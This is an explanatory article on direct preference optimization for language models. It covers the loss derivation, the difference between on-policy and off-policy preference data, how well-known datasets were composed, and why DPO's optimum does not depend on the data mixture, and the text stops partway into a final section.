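# Off-policy preference data in direct preference optimization (DPO): data efficiency and convergence

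## What is DPO, and what do on-policy and off-policy mean?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which one a person or another model preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed it as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the original ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text into instruction tuning, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. DPO is a form of preference tuning. Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B all used DPO or a close variant.

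Standard DPO does not require the model to generate responses during training. It can learn from responses that other models wrote months earlier, and it usually does. The drawbacks of using such data depend on the details of the loss and on how we define a few terms that the literature uses loosely.

### Policies, pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. It builds the response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of the whole is a product:

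$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

In reinforcement-learning terms, the model is a policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. DPO involves two policies. The trained policy, π_θ, changes whenever training updates its parameters θ. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen model, normally the one that training starts from. DPO measures how far the trained policy has moved from the reference policy.

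A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, the winner y_w and the loser y_l. To learn from such pairs one needs an assumption about how the labels come about, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference in reward:

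$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response wins 73% of the time if its reward is one point higher, and 88% if it is two points higher. Labels are therefore noisy, because the better response sometimes loses. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO relies on this. The model also cannot represent cycles, such as people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, as Song, Swamy and colleagues note in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024).

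### The objective and the two-stage method

Reward alone makes a poor target. A policy that pursues a learned reward without restraint can drift towards responses on which the reward estimate is unreliable, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

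The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence here is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses sampled from the policy π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate, and β sets how heavily J penalises it. The optimal policy, π\*, maximises J for a given reference policy and β. Because of the penalty, π\* is generally not the policy with the highest reward. A larger β keeps π\* closer to the reference, and a different reference policy gives a different π\*.

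The older way of pursuing this objective has two stages. The first fits a reward model, a separate network r_φ that scores single responses, by minimising −log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l)) over the preference pairs. This makes the observed labels as likely as possible under Bradley-Terry. In the second stage, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), samples fresh responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the policy to raise J. Song and colleagues point out that the KL penalty alone would require fresh samples, because the KL average is taken over the policy's own responses. The two-stage method is demanding because it requires training or storing several models and generating text inside the training loop.

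### Deriving DPO in four steps

DPO starts from the same objective and removes both the separate reward model and the sampling.

The first step solves the objective on paper. Dividing J by −β and rearranging turns the maximisation into minimising a KL divergence between π and one particular distribution, plus a term that does not depend on π. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide, so that distribution is the optimal policy:

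$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy is the reference policy reweighted to favour responses with higher reward. If β = 0.1 and one response's reward is half a point higher than another's, the reweighting multiplies the odds of the first relative to the second by e⁵, or about 148. The partition function Z(x) rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. The formula is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so estimating it takes a lot of computation.

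The second step runs the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

which expresses the reward through the policy that is optimal for it. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this loses nothing, provided the reference policy gives every response some probability, however small: for each reward function there is then a policy that represents it, up to a constant for each prompt.

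In the third step the troublesome term disappears. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, and both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) occurs in each reward and cancels:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h^*(y_1)-h^*(y_2)\,]\big),\qquad h^*(y)=\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The fourth step puts the trainable policy π_θ in the place of π\* and looks for the parameters that make the labels in the dataset D most likely. The result is a logistic loss, the kind used to train any two-way classifier:

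$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The quantity β log(π_θ/π_ref) is the implicit reward of a response, and the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's is the margin. DPO does learn a reward model, which Lambert notes is commonly misunderstood, and the language model itself serves as that reward model. The derivation shows that the optimal policy predicts the preferences correctly. It does not establish under what conditions training reaches that policy, which is a question of convergence.

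### One pair, with numbers

The gradient of the loss shows what an update does:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where r̂_θ stands for the implicit reward. Descending this gradient pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down. The σ factor in front is the gradient weight of the pair. It equals one minus the probability that the policy currently assigns to the observed label, so pairs that the policy orders wrongly pull hardest. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the model's output could degenerate.

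Suppose β = 0.1, the DPO paper's default, and that partway through training the log ratio log(π_θ/π_ref) is +2 for the winner and −3 for the loser. The trained policy then gives the winner about 7.4 times the probability that the reference policy does, and the loser about a twentieth. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. The predicted preference is σ(0.5) = 0.62, the loss is −log 0.62 = 0.47, and the gradient weight is 1 − 0.62 = 0.38.

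| Situation | Margin | Predicted preference for the labelled winner | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training, both policies identical | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Log ratios +2 and −3, β = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Same responses and β, label reversed | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Log ratios +2 and −3, β = 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The last row uses the β that Rafailov and colleagues chose for summarisation. With this larger β, the same movement away from the reference policy counts as a much more confident prediction, so the pair contributes almost nothing to training.

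The loss depends only on the gap between the log ratios. Log ratios of −4 and −9 would give the same margin of 0.5, although both responses would be less likely than under the reference policy. Lambert describes this as a familiar pattern in practice, with both probabilities falling and the losing response's falling further. The lost probability has to go to other responses, and the loss on this pair does not control which ones.

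Computing the loss does not require sampling from π_θ. The dataset supplies the responses, and the two policies only assign probabilities to them. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) lists this as one of DPO's advantages, since the responses can come from another model. It also lists as a drawback the lack of a theoretical guarantee on how much the expected reward rises as the loss falls.

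### Who wrote the responses, and is the dataset fixed?

Researchers often merge two questions about preference data, whether the dataset stays fixed during training and where the responses came from. Training is offline if the dataset stays fixed and online if new comparisons keep arriving, regardless of where the responses came from. Data are on-policy if the responses were sampled from the current version of the model being trained, and off-policy if they were sampled from any other distribution. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) organizes its whole survey around the source of the responses and treats offline versus online as a related but different distinction.

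Under the strict definition in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a preference pair is on-policy only if both responses come from the policy as it stands at the training step that uses them. Pairs sampled from the starting model become off-policy after the first update, because the update changes the policy. Responses from any older version of the model are also off-policy, just as responses from a different model would be.

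| | Current model wrote the responses | Another or older model wrote them |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset fixed before training | Possible only at the first update | Standard DPO |
| New comparisons arrive during training | On-policy DPO | New labels on stored or borrowed responses |

Offline training therefore becomes off-policy almost as soon as it starts, but off-policy training can also collect new data as it goes. In classic off-policy reinforcement learning, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues describe it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), each new policy adds its experience to a buffer, and the next policy learns from everything in the buffer. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner trains on data collected once and has no further contact with its environment. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this an extreme instance of off-policy learning.

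On-policy DPO works in rounds. The trainer samples pairs from the latest policy, obtains labels for them, updates the policy and samples again. The policy changes during each round, so the pairs gradually become off-policy. Shorter rounds reduce this problem, and Guo and colleagues sample new pairs at every step. The reference policy can stay fixed while the data are refreshed. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) analyses an online procedure in which the latest policy generates the responses in each round, but every update remains relative to the original reference, so the optimum stays the same as the data change.

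The two-stage method combines off-policy and on-policy training, which explains much of the confusion over these terms. Its reward model typically learns from a fixed set of off-policy pairs, while its reinforcement-learning stage is on-policy, and papers commonly call the whole procedure "online". *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the field has no agreed definition. Some researchers class RLHF with a frozen reward model as offline because, in their view, a static model cannot stand in for the environment. The survey itself counts RLHF as online and DPO as offline. The offline label fits DPO only as people usually run it, with fixed data, and the loss formula stays the same if the data change during training. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), discussing work by Tang and colleagues,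 observes that an offline algorithm whose data keep changing functions as an online one.

### Coverage and data efficiency

Most preference datasets contain responses from several models. The data mixture, μ, is the weighted combination of those models. Its coverage is how well it represents the responses that a given policy would produce. For example, if a policy gives an answer 20% of the time and the mixture gives it 1% of the time, that answer is twenty times rarer in the data than in the policy's output. If the mixture never produces the answer, no amount of data from it will include a direct comparison involving that answer.

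Coverage is relative to a policy, and it is distinct from which model wrote the responses. Responses from a varied mixture of outside models may cover the optimal policy well, while samples from the model being trained may cover it badly if that model rarely writes the responses people would like best.

Data efficiency describes how few labelled comparisons a method needs to reach a given quality of policy. It excludes the costs of computing and generating text, which can rise even as the number of labels falls. A method that needs 10,000 labels and generates a million responses during training is five times as data-efficient as one that needs 50,000 labels and generates none, but it may still cost more to run. Labels are worth counting separately because they are often the scarce resource. Guo and colleagues judged human labelling during training prohibitively expensive and used a language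 model as annotator instead. The model's judgements are cheaper, but they also count as labelled comparisons.

*Reinforcement Learning* describes off-policy methods as potentially much more sample-efficient than on-policy methods because they can use data from multiple sources. In that setting, the aim is to reduce interaction with an environment. In DPO, reusing old preference pairs likewise saves the cost of buying new ones, but an old pair may not improve the current policy as much as a new pair would. That depends on which responses the pair compares.

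## Why is a preference dataset collected in advance off-policy?

In the original description of DPO, Rafailov and colleagues sample two responses to every prompt from the reference policy, have people label them, and then minimise the loss on the resulting pairs. The data start out on-policy because the reference policy is the model about to be trained.

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model" notes that in practice one would rather reuse public preference datasets than generate responses and collect labels. Its experiments did both. To train a model to continue film reviews positively, the researchers sampled pairs from their own fine-tuned GPT-2 and labelled them with a sentiment classifier. For summarising Reddit posts, they used comparisons that OpenAI had collected on other models. For dialogue, they used Anthropic's comparisons of responses from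 a large model that the paper describes as unknown. Standard DPO is much more like the summarisation and dialogue experiments than the film-review one.

### A dataset as a mixture of models

Suppose K sources wrote the responses in a dataset, most of them language models and perhaps some of them people, and source k wrote a share w_k of the total. A response picked at random then follows the data mixture

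$$\mu(y\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\pi_k(y\mid x),\qquad w_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_k w_k=1$$

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) uses the same symbol for the source of the responses, whether it is a single model or an existing dataset. It treats learning from these responses as a case of distribution shift, where the distribution that produced the training examples differs from the target distribution, which here is the optimal policy.

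DPO learns from pairs, and μ alone does not determine which responses end up together. If w_jk is the share of pairs that set a response from source j against one from source k, the pairs follow

$$\rho(y_1,y_2\mid x)=\sum_{j,k} w_{jk}\,\pi_j(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_k(y_2\mid x)$$

Two datasets can have the same μ even though one always compares a model with itself and the other always compares different models.

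A preference dataset collected in advance can differ from what the policy in training would write for three separate reasons. One is that the responses come from sources that differ from one another. Suppose two models each write half of the responses, and one answers a certain prompt with a bulleted list 90% of the time while the other does so 10% of the time. Lists then make up 50% of the responses to that prompt, which matches neither model. Even if we train one of the two models, the data won't match it, because the other model wrote half of the responses.

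The dataset's responses may also all come from sources other than the reference policy. The reference policy may then assign many of them a very low probability, because they are phrased differently from its own outputs or contain facts it has not learned.

Training moves the policy away even from data it generated itself. Suppose the reference policy gives three answers, A, B and C, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.3. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies these probabilities by 1, e and e³ and rescales them, which gives 17.5%, 23.8% and 58.7%. C appears in 19% of pairs sampled from the reference policy, but would appear in 83% of pairs sampled from the optimal policy. Successful training therefore creates a gap between the data and the policy, unless all responses to a prompt have the same reward. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct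 Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) attributes part of the weakness of offline methods to this gap, because the policy trains on the reference model's responses but has to continue from its own once deployed.

### Who wrote the responses in three well-known datasets

The oldest of the three is the TL;DR dataset, named after the internet shorthand for a summary. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts. They sent pairs to labellers in large batches and trained new reward models on all the labels gathered so far. Each batch drew on whichever policies seemed best at the time, and they say that they had no systematic plan. They did publish how many labels each combination of sources received. Adding up the counts behind their final reward models, about 64,700 comparisons,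 gives this composition:

| Who wrote the summaries | Number of models | Share of the responses in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The people who wrote the Reddit posts | none | 22% |
| Models trained to imitate human summaries | 6 | 50% |
| Best-of-N: the highest-scoring of N samples from such a model | 10 | 10% |
| Models trained with PPO | 4 | 18% |

The sources contributed very unequal shares of the responses. One early model with 1.3 billion parameters generated 30% of them. The two supervised models that Stiennon and colleagues used to initialize their final policies together generated 3.5%, excluding best-of-N samples, and the final policies generated none. About 41% of the comparisons were between two summaries from the same source.

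Some of the sources are also far apart. The KL divergence from the supervised model is 1.2 for the mildest best-of-N policy and 19 for the most heavily optimised PPO policy. A divergence of 19 means that, on a geometric average, the PPO policy's summaries are e¹⁹, or about 180 million, times as likely under that policy as under the supervised model. Small differences in word choice can compound to this ratio, since over a summary of nearly 48 tokens, the limit for this task, it is a factor of only about 1.5 per token.

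Rafailov and colleagues describe these comparisons as samples from a different but similarly trained supervised model. According to the published counts, that description fits about half of the responses. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) more accurately states that the two summaries often came from different policies.

Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset has a clearer structure. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with models that almost always had 52 billion parameters. At each turn, the worker saw two responses, from one model or from two, and chose the more helpful. In red-teaming conversations, where workers tried to provoke bad behaviour, they chose the more harmful response instead. The data came in three rounds:

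| Round | Models that wrote the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | One initial model, trained to behave as if prompted with examples of good dialogue | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same kind of model, with a reward model choosing among usually 16 samples | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | A series of RLHF models, updated about weekly for around five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

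The mixture weights here depend on the prompt. The initial model, without any selection, supplied 95% of the red-teaming comparisons but only 37% of the helpfulness ones. In the combined training data, most responses to harmful requests therefore come from this early model.

The prompts also contain model-written text. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons, and after each one the worker continued from the response they had chosen. By the third or fourth comparison, the prompt includes several turns written by Anthropic's models. Sampling new final responses from the model being trained would leave those earlier turns unchanged.

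Bai and colleagues kept the online round close to on-policy for their own models by replacing the models every week. But every response in it was off-policy for Pythia-2.8B, the small open model that Rafailov and colleagues trained on Anthropic's data a year later. Whether a dataset is off-policy therefore depends on which model is being trained on it.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) deliberately drew the responses in *UltraFeedback* from a mix of 17 models: three commercial ones (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Bard), ten from the LLaMA family and four others, including Falcon-40B-Instruct and Pythia-12B. For each of 63,967 prompts, they picked four different models at random, so every pair compares responses from two different models. GPT-4 scored the responses, nearly 256,000 in all. If every model was equally likely to be picked, each answered about 24% of the prompts.

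Cui and colleagues wanted this variety so that a reward model would not score responses by style instead of quality. The pool includes several sizes of the same model family, so the same writing style appears in both good and bad responses. They also gave each model a randomly chosen principle to follow, such as an instruction about honesty, so even one model's answers to one prompt come from several distributions.

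DPO needs pairs, but UltraFeedback provides four scored responses per prompt. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a version with 61,100 training pairs, in which the response with the highest overall score is the winner and a random one of the other three is the loser. This selection changes the mixture of models again, because models that GPT-4 rates highly supply a larger share of the winners than of the losers. Model pools have since grown, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) draws on 30 models from 12 families, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters.

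### Why developers reuse old comparisons

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) compared a reward model that kept learning from new comparisons as the policy improved with one that learned only from the original model's responses. On TL;DR summaries, labellers preferred the policy trained with new comparisons 71% of the time. On simpler tasks, such as continuing a text in a given style, the fixed data worked about as well and made the process much simpler. These experiments trained separate reward models, so they do not test DPO. The following year, Stiennon and colleagues switched entirely to collecting labels in large batches, one of two changes meant to improve label quality.

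Human labels are slow and expensive because they depend on a limited supply of careful people. Roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of Bai and colleagues' data. Of the five human-labelled preference datasets that Cui and colleagues list for comparison, three have fewer than 20,000 pairs. Replacing people with GPT-4 made a much larger dataset affordable, but a million or so GPT-4 judgements still cost money, so there is a strong incentive to use them for more than one model.

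Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) reused preference data on a large scale in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained Tülu 2 13B with DPO on 14 existing datasets, two of which were UltraFeedback with different scoring. The datasets ranged from about 7,000 to 500,000 pairs. The two largest consisted of web posts that people, not language models, had written and other people had voted on. Collecting comparisons of Tülu 2's own responses on this scale would have been a big project in itself.

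The best results came from UltraFeedback, even though Tülu 2 is not one of the 17 models that wrote its responses. DPO on its 60,908 pairs raised the average benchmark score from 56.8 to 61.0. The two web datasets, with 500,000 pairs each, raised it only to 56.9 and 57.8. Ivison and colleagues found that scoring each response on several aspects mattered more than the quality of the models that wrote the responses. Off-policy pairs can therefore be useful, but the comparison included no pairs from Tülu 2 itself, so it doesn't establish whether those would have been better.

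### Fitting the reference policy to the data

Borrowing a dataset leaves DPO with a practical problem: which model should serve as the reference policy? Rafailov and colleagues use the supervised model that generated the responses whenever it is available. If it is not, they fine-tune some other model to imitate the preferred responses, and use the result as the reference:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w)\sim D}\big[\log\pi(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

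"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" fine-tunes Pythia-2.8B on the preferred responses in Anthropic's dialogue dataset, then runs DPO on the same pairs. The fine-tuning is meant to bring the reference policy closer to the model that wrote the data, which was unavailable. Among the computationally efficient methods tested, only DPO produced responses that GPT-4 judged better than the dataset's preferred responses.

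The remedy narrows the gap without closing it. For one thing, it imitates the winners, whose distribution differs from μ. If the two responses in each pair are independent draws from μ, the winners follow

$$\pi_{\mathrm{win}}(y\mid x)=2\,\mu(y\mid x)\;\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[p(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]$$

For example, suppose a dataset contains two responses equally often and people prefer the better one 73% of the time. The better one then makes up 62% of the winners, so the fitted reference policy already gives it a higher probability. Because the optimal policy is defined relative to the reference, DPO's optimum is slightly different from what it would be with μ as the reference.

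A model with 2.8 billion parameters also cannot imitate everything that a 52-billion-parameter model writes, and a single fitted model has to average over all the sources in the mixture. The fit also describes the policy only at its new starting point, before DPO moves it away.

The practice has persisted nonetheless. *Self-Exploring Language Models* (2024) gives the same advice, but also offers the option of using the existing supervised model as the reference. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) treats the practice as a setting to tune. It runs each method with and without extra fine-tuning on the preferred responses, and combines each choice with three sources of responses: the original dataset, the best and worst of six responses from the model before training, or two random ones of those six. The six resulting settings are meant to let each method compete under the one that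 suits it best.

### Offline pairs from the model's own responses

A fixed dataset can consist of the model's own responses if they are sampled before DPO begins. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, did this for a deep research agent, a model that answers difficult questions through many rounds of web search. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 33,000 records of proprietary models solving such tasks. The fine-tuned model then attempted each task several times, and a stronger language model scored the attempts on logical consistency, factual correctness and overall quality.

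Zhou and colleagues paired each of the two best attempts at a task with each of the two worst and kept only pairs whose winner scored strictly higher, which left about 21,000 pairs. The frozen fine-tuned model generated all the attempts and also served as the reference policy, so the data begin close to on-policy. This is close to the procedure that the DPO paper outlines, with a language model in place of the human labellers.

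The preference pairs are not exactly on-policy at the start of training, because choosing the model's best and worst attempts over-represents the extremes and drops the ordinary attempts in between. The attempts also include search results and web pages, which the model read but did not write.

Zhou and colleagues used DPO on stored attempts to save money and time. They found that 50 steps of online reinforcement learning on the same kind of task cost about $350 in web search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. DPO on the stored attempts needed no further searches. It raised the model's score from 24.2 to 26.6 on BrowseComp-ZH, a test of web research in Chinese, and from 47.6 to 51.5 on GAIA, a test for general assistants. Those figures compare the model before and after DPO, so we cannot tell from them how much of the gain came from using its own attempts instead of another model's.

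### Measuring the gap

The DPO loss itself is no help in detecting off-policy data at the start of training, when it is 0.69 on every pair, whoever wrote the responses. A better measure is the log-probability that the current model assigns to the dataset's responses. For a given prompt, its average splits into two parts:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=H(\mu)+\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

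Here H(μ) is the entropy of the mixture, which is higher when its responses are more varied. It does not depend on the model being trained, so if the average log-probability of a fixed set of responses falls by 10 during training, the KL divergence from the mixture to the policy rises by 10.

Comparing log-probabilities between datasets takes more care. A very varied dataset has a low average log-probability even under a model that matches it perfectly, and long responses have lower totals than short ones. It helps to divide each total by the number of tokens and to score some of the model's own fresh responses as a baseline. If the model's own tokens have an average log-probability of −0.3 and the dataset's tokens −0.9, the dataset's tokens are typically a little over half as likely as the model's own, and the total log-probability over 200 tokens is 120 lower.

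The measure can also miss responses that the model writes but the dataset lacks, because it only shows whether the model would write what is in the dataset. Suppose a model answers in English half the time and in French half the time, and the dataset contains only its English answers. The KL divergence from the data to the model is then log 2, or 0.69, which looks harmless even though half of the model's output is absent from the data. Detecting this requires samples from the model and, preferably, the probabilities that the original generators would assign to them. With closed models such as Bard among the generators, nobody outside the company can compute those probabilities.

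*DPO-Shift* (2025) measured the log-probabilities of responses in held-out test pairs before and after DPO. Both the winning and losing responses became much less likely. By the equation above, the policy had moved away from both, so the dataset was further off-policy after training than before.

A preference pair can still be useful when its responses come from a model quite different from the one being trained. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that Zephyr-7B improved when it trained on responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and concludes that distribution shift may not be the main influence on the result.

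## Would DPO reach the optimal policy with unlimited, diverse data?

In an idealised setting, DPO would reach the optimal policy π\*. Its loss would have its minimum there whatever the data mixture, even if the responses came from models whose outputs are nothing like those of the one in training. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar et al., 2024) observes that the common methods of preference training all have the same optimal policy in theory, but reaching it would take full data coverage and infinite computation.

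### Why the loss is lowest at the optimal policy

Take one prompt and suppose that labelled pairs never run out. Chance no longer affects the average loss. What matters is ρ(y₁, y₂), the frequency of each pair, and p\*(y₁ ≻ y₂), the true probability that a label favours y₁. Write q_π(y₁ ≻ y₂) for the preference that a policy π predicts, which is σ applied to the difference between the two implicit rewards. The loss is then

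$$\mathcal{L}(\pi)=\sum_{y_1,y_2}\rho(y_1,y_2)\,\big[-p^*\log q_\pi-(1-p^*)\log(1-q_\pi)\big]$$

The bracket splits into the entropy of the label, which no policy can change, and a KL divergence between the true and the predicted preference:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi)=\text{constant}+\sum_{y_1,y_2}\rho(y_1,y_2)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*\,\|\,q_\pi\big)$$

Each KL term is zero if the prediction is exactly right and positive otherwise. If people prefer one response 73% of the time, predicting 73% gives an average loss of 0.58. Predicting 50% gives 0.69, and an overconfident prediction of 90% gives 0.70.

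If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the derivation of DPO shows that π\* predicts the correct preference probability for every pair. All the KL terms are then zero, so π\* minimises the loss for every ρ.

We still have to rule out other minimisers. Any policy that does as well as π\* must also predict the true preference on every pair that occurs. Because σ is strictly increasing, the margin on each such pair must equal the true reward difference r(y₁) − r(y₂). Now picture each response as a dot, and draw a line between two dots if the data ever compare them. Reward differences add up along a path, so comparing A with B and B with C also fixes the difference between A and C. If the lines connect all the responses that the reference policy can produce, the policy's implicit reward equals the true reward everywhere, up to one constant c for the prompt:

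$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=r(x,y)+c\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi(y\mid x)=e^{c/\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The probabilities must sum to one, so e^{c/β} equals 1/Z(x). This gives the formula for π\*, so no other policy minimises the loss.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, derive the same optimum in a different way. They score each response y by its average log-odds of beating a response drawn from μ. Under Bradley-Terry, those log-odds are a reward difference, so the score is r(y) minus the average reward under μ. Changing μ shifts every response's score by the same amount, so the optimal policy does not change.

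### What the DPO paper establishes

Rafailov and colleagues prove a related but narrower result. Their Theorem 1, which supports the second step of DPO's derivation, states that every reward function has a policy that represents it, up to a constant for each prompt. They prove in a further proposition that this policy is unique.

Theorem 1 concerns what policies can represent and would hold even if the dataset were empty. On learning from data, Rafailov and colleagues point out that DPO is equivalent to fitting a Bradley-Terry model. They conclude that, under a "suitable assumption" about the data distribution, DPO inherits properties such as consistency, meaning that the estimate converges to the truth as data accumulate. They cite earlier statistical work on the Bradley-Terry model for that assumption. In the proof above, the corresponding assumption is that the comparisons are connected.

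### Three responses and two mixtures

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses and β = 1:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × e^reward | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.21 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 1.75, and dividing each entry by Z gives the last column. The optimal policy still produces A slightly more often than B, although B is better, because the reference policy strongly favours A.

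Now train on two datasets, each with unlimited labels. One consists of 90% AB pairs and 10% BC pairs, and the other has the proportions reversed. Neither contains a single AC pair. Write u for the policy's margin of B over A and v for its margin of C over B. With a share w of AB pairs, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=w\,\ell(u)+(1-w)\,\ell(v),\qquad \ell(m)=-0.73\log\sigma(m)-0.27\log\sigma(-m)$$

The function ℓ is smallest at a margin of 1, where σ(1) = 0.73. A policy over three responses can set u and v separately, so the loss is lowest at u = v = 1 for any w strictly between 0 and 1. The odds of B against A are then (0.25/0.70) × e = 0.97, and those of C against B are (0.05/0.25) × e = 0.54. The probabilities of A, B and C are therefore 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21 again.

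| | 90% AB, 10% BC | 10% AB, 90% BC |
|---|---|---|
| Share of A, B and C among the responses | 45%, 50%, 5% | 5%, 50%, 45% |
| Lowest possible loss | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Policy that minimises the DPO loss | 40%, 39%, 21% | 40%, 39%, 21% |
| Policy that imitates the winners | 24%, 68%, 7% | 3%, 32%, 66% |

The last row shows the result of instead fine-tuning the model to reproduce the preferred responses. The fine-tuned model learns to produce each response in proportion to how often it wins, which depends heavily on how often the response appears in the dataset. DPO learns how often one response beats another when the two are compared, which is the same in both datasets. DPO also predicts that C beats A 88% of the time, although its training data contains no comparison of the two.

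For the same reason, DPO needs no importance weights in this setting. Importance weighting multiplies each example by the ratio of its probability under the policy of interest to its probability in the data. Methods that estimate a policy's expected reward from another policy's samples need these weights because the average reward depends on which policy produced the samples. In DPO's loss, positive weights would only replace ρ with another distribution over the same pairs, without changing the minimiser.

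The mixture does affect how quickly training reaches the optimal policy. At the start of training, the slope of the loss with respect to the AB margin is 0.23w, so it is nine times as steep for the first dataset as for the second. With a limited number of labels, the estimate for the rarer kind of pair would also be noisier.

Su, Zhu and colleagues (*Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, 2025) dispute that DPO's target is π\*. They compare DPO with a loss that measures the gap between true and predicted preferences on pairs from the current policy. The two losses differ by an entropy term and a term that reflects the distance between the current policy and the source of the data. Su and colleagues infer from this that offline data shift DPO's target.

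That conclusion doesn't follow if the conditions of the proof hold. Two losses can differ in value almost everywhere and still have the same minimum, as (z − 1)² and 5(z − 1)² do. At π\* every predicted preference is correct, so the average gap is zero whatever the source of the pairs. The entropy term doesn't shift DPO's minimum either, because the label entropy is constant on a fixed dataset. The objection is stronger when no available policy can match all the preferences, since the mixture of pairs then determines which errors add most to the loss.

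### The conditions

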